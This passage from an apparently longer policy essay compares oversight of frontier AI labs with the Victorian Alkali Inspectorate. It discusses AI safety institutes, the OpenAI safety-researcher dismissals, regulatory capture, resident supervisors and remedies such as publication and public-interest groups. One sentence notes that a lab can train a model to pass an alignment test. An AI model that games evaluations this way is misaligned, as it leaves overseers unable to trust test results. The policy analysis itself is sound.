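Former lab staff know where to look, and there is no sign in the alkali record that experience in industry ruined inspectors. The Inspectorate's trouble came more from sharing industry's outlook, which a ban on shareholdings would not change. The greater worry is officials leaving for labs, since an official who hopes for a job at a lab may not want to upset it. A cooling-off period would help, but it would deter some good candidates. If a lab would pay an inspector £1 million a year and AISI pays £145,000, a two-year ban costs that inspector about £1.7 million in lost earnings.

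In Washington the pressure on the testers has come from politicians. The White House removed the US centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration dislikes Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president would bring the centre prominence and money.

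The centre's remit also includes both testing models for dangerous capabilities and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and these two jobs can conflict (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). When the government first renamed the centre in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies 2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute study of how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions, found that giving a regulator secondary goals such as competitiveness can weaken safety without much public benefit. The Alkali Inspectorate had no such goal in its statute, but it worked for ministers who badly wanted cement, which had much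 the same effect.

AI firms are also more important to the economy than any alkali maker was. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic, worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, could soon be worth $900 billion, about 10,000 times AISI's annual budget. Governments hope these firms will bring growth and military advantage. Because there are so few of them, a regulator that quarrels with one loses access to a large part of what it is supposed to watch.

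### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, and that talking to METR was the job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In a letter, the three also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

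Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A lab has good reason to keep some secrets, since details of an unreleased model could help a competitor or an attacker, and even a well-meaning employee can handle them carelessly. But OpenAI itself wrote the policy, investigated the breach and decided the penalty. Whatever happened in this case, employees elsewhere will have noticed that contact with an evaluator can lead to a dispute over their jobs.

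A legal right for inspectors to question staff would remove much of that risk, because an employee who answered an inspector would be complying with the law. California's SB 53 protects some safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not appear to protect reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

### "Regulatory capture" and the antitrust suit

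David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In October 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting small companies from SB 53.

Sacks's argument is partly right. Suppose that outside testing and resident evaluators cost each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that takes in $20 billion a year, and 20% for a start-up that takes in $100 million. Stigler thought industries sought regulation for this sort of protection from smaller competitors. Exempting small firms would solve this problem but create another, because if dangerous capabilities are getting cheaper to build, an exempt firm may eventually have them.

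By Carpenter and Moss's test, though, the charge is premature. Anthropic wants a law and is working to get one, but to call that capture, Sacks would also have to show that the law moved away from the public interest, and no law exists yet. The plan would let officials block Anthropic's own models, which a company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to request. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which industry gets rules weakened or abandoned. Several business leaders were among those with influence over the president when officials argued over Anthropic's models in June, so industry influence can also work against regulation.

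Cooperation between the labs has also been challenged in court. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could talk about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

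American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, so the subscribers will probably need to show a private understanding beyond the speeches and essays. But the worry behind the suit is reasonable, because an agreement to go slower for safety can look the same from outside as one to go slower for profit. If an official sets a standard and explains it in public, the labs don't need to agree on anything among themselves.

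### Supervisors with wide discretion

Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a model taken mainly from banking. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at any level, look at new products before launch, and demand changes when something worries them. Wills defines supervision by its powers to gather information and its discretion over what to do with it. Under his proposal, a statute would forbid a company to train a model above some threshold of computing power unless it submitted to supervision. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the threshold would need to be set carefully.

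At first the supervisors would mostly collect reports, sit in on meetings and spread good safety practices from one lab to another. This would resemble Robert Angus Smith's work at the Alkali Inspectorate. If the supervisors later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence, which are powers Smith never had.

Wills warns that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when the firms pay far better. They may also use their discretion arbitrarily or let their remit grow, and their files would attract spies. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, concludes that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve that goal. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

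A misuse filter may not need a supervisor with wide discretion if outsiders can test it against a published limit. Outside testing is less useful for alignment, because a lab can train a model to pass a test, and for internal use, because there may be no release to trigger one. In those two cases, the choice is probably between a supervisor inside the company and taking the company's word.

A more demanding version would give each lab its own permanent team, which would receive reports and data continuously between deeper examinations. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of its eight most important banks, and American nuclear plants have resident inspectors. The cost per firm is high, but the total is low when there are few firms. Twenty supervisors for each of six labs would make 120 people. At AISI's top ordinary salary, their pay would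 come to £17.4 million a year, about a quarter of AISI's budget, and a levy on the labs could cover it.

Such a team would learn how a particular lab makes its decisions, and it would be there between releases, when the lab is using new models to build the next ones. The nearest alkali precedent, Ballard's work at St Helens, went well. But people who spend years inside one company tend to adopt its view of what is reasonable. The team would also still depend on documents the company prepares, since 20 people cannot read everything that thousands write.

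Banking also shows that supervisors can know about problems without getting them fixed. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had not made it fix its problems quickly enough. Infraction letters had the same weakness when no prosecution followed. Each warning from AI supervisors would need a deadline, after which a restriction would take effect unless a senior official signed a public decision to waive it.

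### Remedies against capture

The history of pollution regulation most strongly supports publishing inspectors' findings. Secrecy protected both firms and inspectors from scrutiny, and the public registers of the 1990s seem to have pushed firms to improve.

The United States has moved the other way. In June 2026 the government told the US centre to stop publishing its evaluations, according to reports that prompted Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). An executive order that month had set up a separate, classified process for judging models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, supported the security work but asked that the centre's research be published "to the extent possible". The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it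 by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AISI publishes more but keeps a lot of its research private.

Some of this secrecy is justified, but an inspectorate could publish how long its experts took to break a model, and whether the lab fixed the problem, without publishing the method.

Rotating inspectors has weaker support. Bank regulators commonly move supervisors to a different institution every few years so that nobody grows too close to one firm. Rotation might have shortened some of the generous deadlines that alkali inspectors gave industry. But St Helens lost a good inspector when the Board moved Ballard away, and an official who has just learned how one lab works is hard to replace. Examining one question at every lab at the same time seems better. Smith could press a reluctant owner because he had seen the works next door,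 and inspectors who compare labs would know more and depend less on any single firm's account.

Having several evaluators would help for a similar reason. Nobody outside the Inspectorate could tell a sound refusal to prosecute from a timid one, and progress on cement came partly from outside it, through the injunctions at Wishaw. The benefit disappears if the lab chooses and pays its evaluators, since it will tend to choose agreeable ones. A draft bill in Congress, described in Transformer, would have the US centre license the auditors, though labs would not have to follow their recommendations. Smakman and Davies conclude from other industries that regulators and independent bodies should design the tests themselves.

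The historical record contains almost nothing about protection for staff who report problems. It has no good example of an alkali worker going to an inspector, though furnace workers were best placed to expose fraud by managers. Protection is more necessary for AI staff, because neighbours could smell the fumes from an alkali works but have no comparable way to notice a badly aligned model. The EU office has opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and the Commons committee lists insufficient whistleblower protection among Britain's ten gaps. Protection should cover conversations with approved outside evaluators as well as with officials.

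The last remedy comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The book points out that the long, friendly dealings that let a regulator and a firm cooperate also let the firm capture the regulator. Rotating inspectors would reduce both cooperation and capture, so the book instead proposes adding a public-interest group with access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to take the firm to court. To keep this group from being captured too, rival groups should be able to compete for its place.

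Nobody in the alkali system had all of these rights. The European system that followed gave environmental groups a seat and access to the data, and it removed several of the Inspectorate's faults. This supports the idea reasonably well, though many other things changed at the same time. It also matters who takes the seat, because in St Helens the alkali makers ran the council that spoke for the town.

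An AI version would have to handle secrets. The group's experts could see test results and safeguard designs under the same confidentiality rules as officials, and publish only their opinion of whether the standard was strict enough. Finding independent experts may be harder than clearing them to see this material, since many people who understand frontier models well enough to argue with a lab have worked at one, hope to, or have friends there. A competitor could also abuse the right to sue by quietly funding a group to delay a rival's model. A court could address this by making the group disclose its funders.
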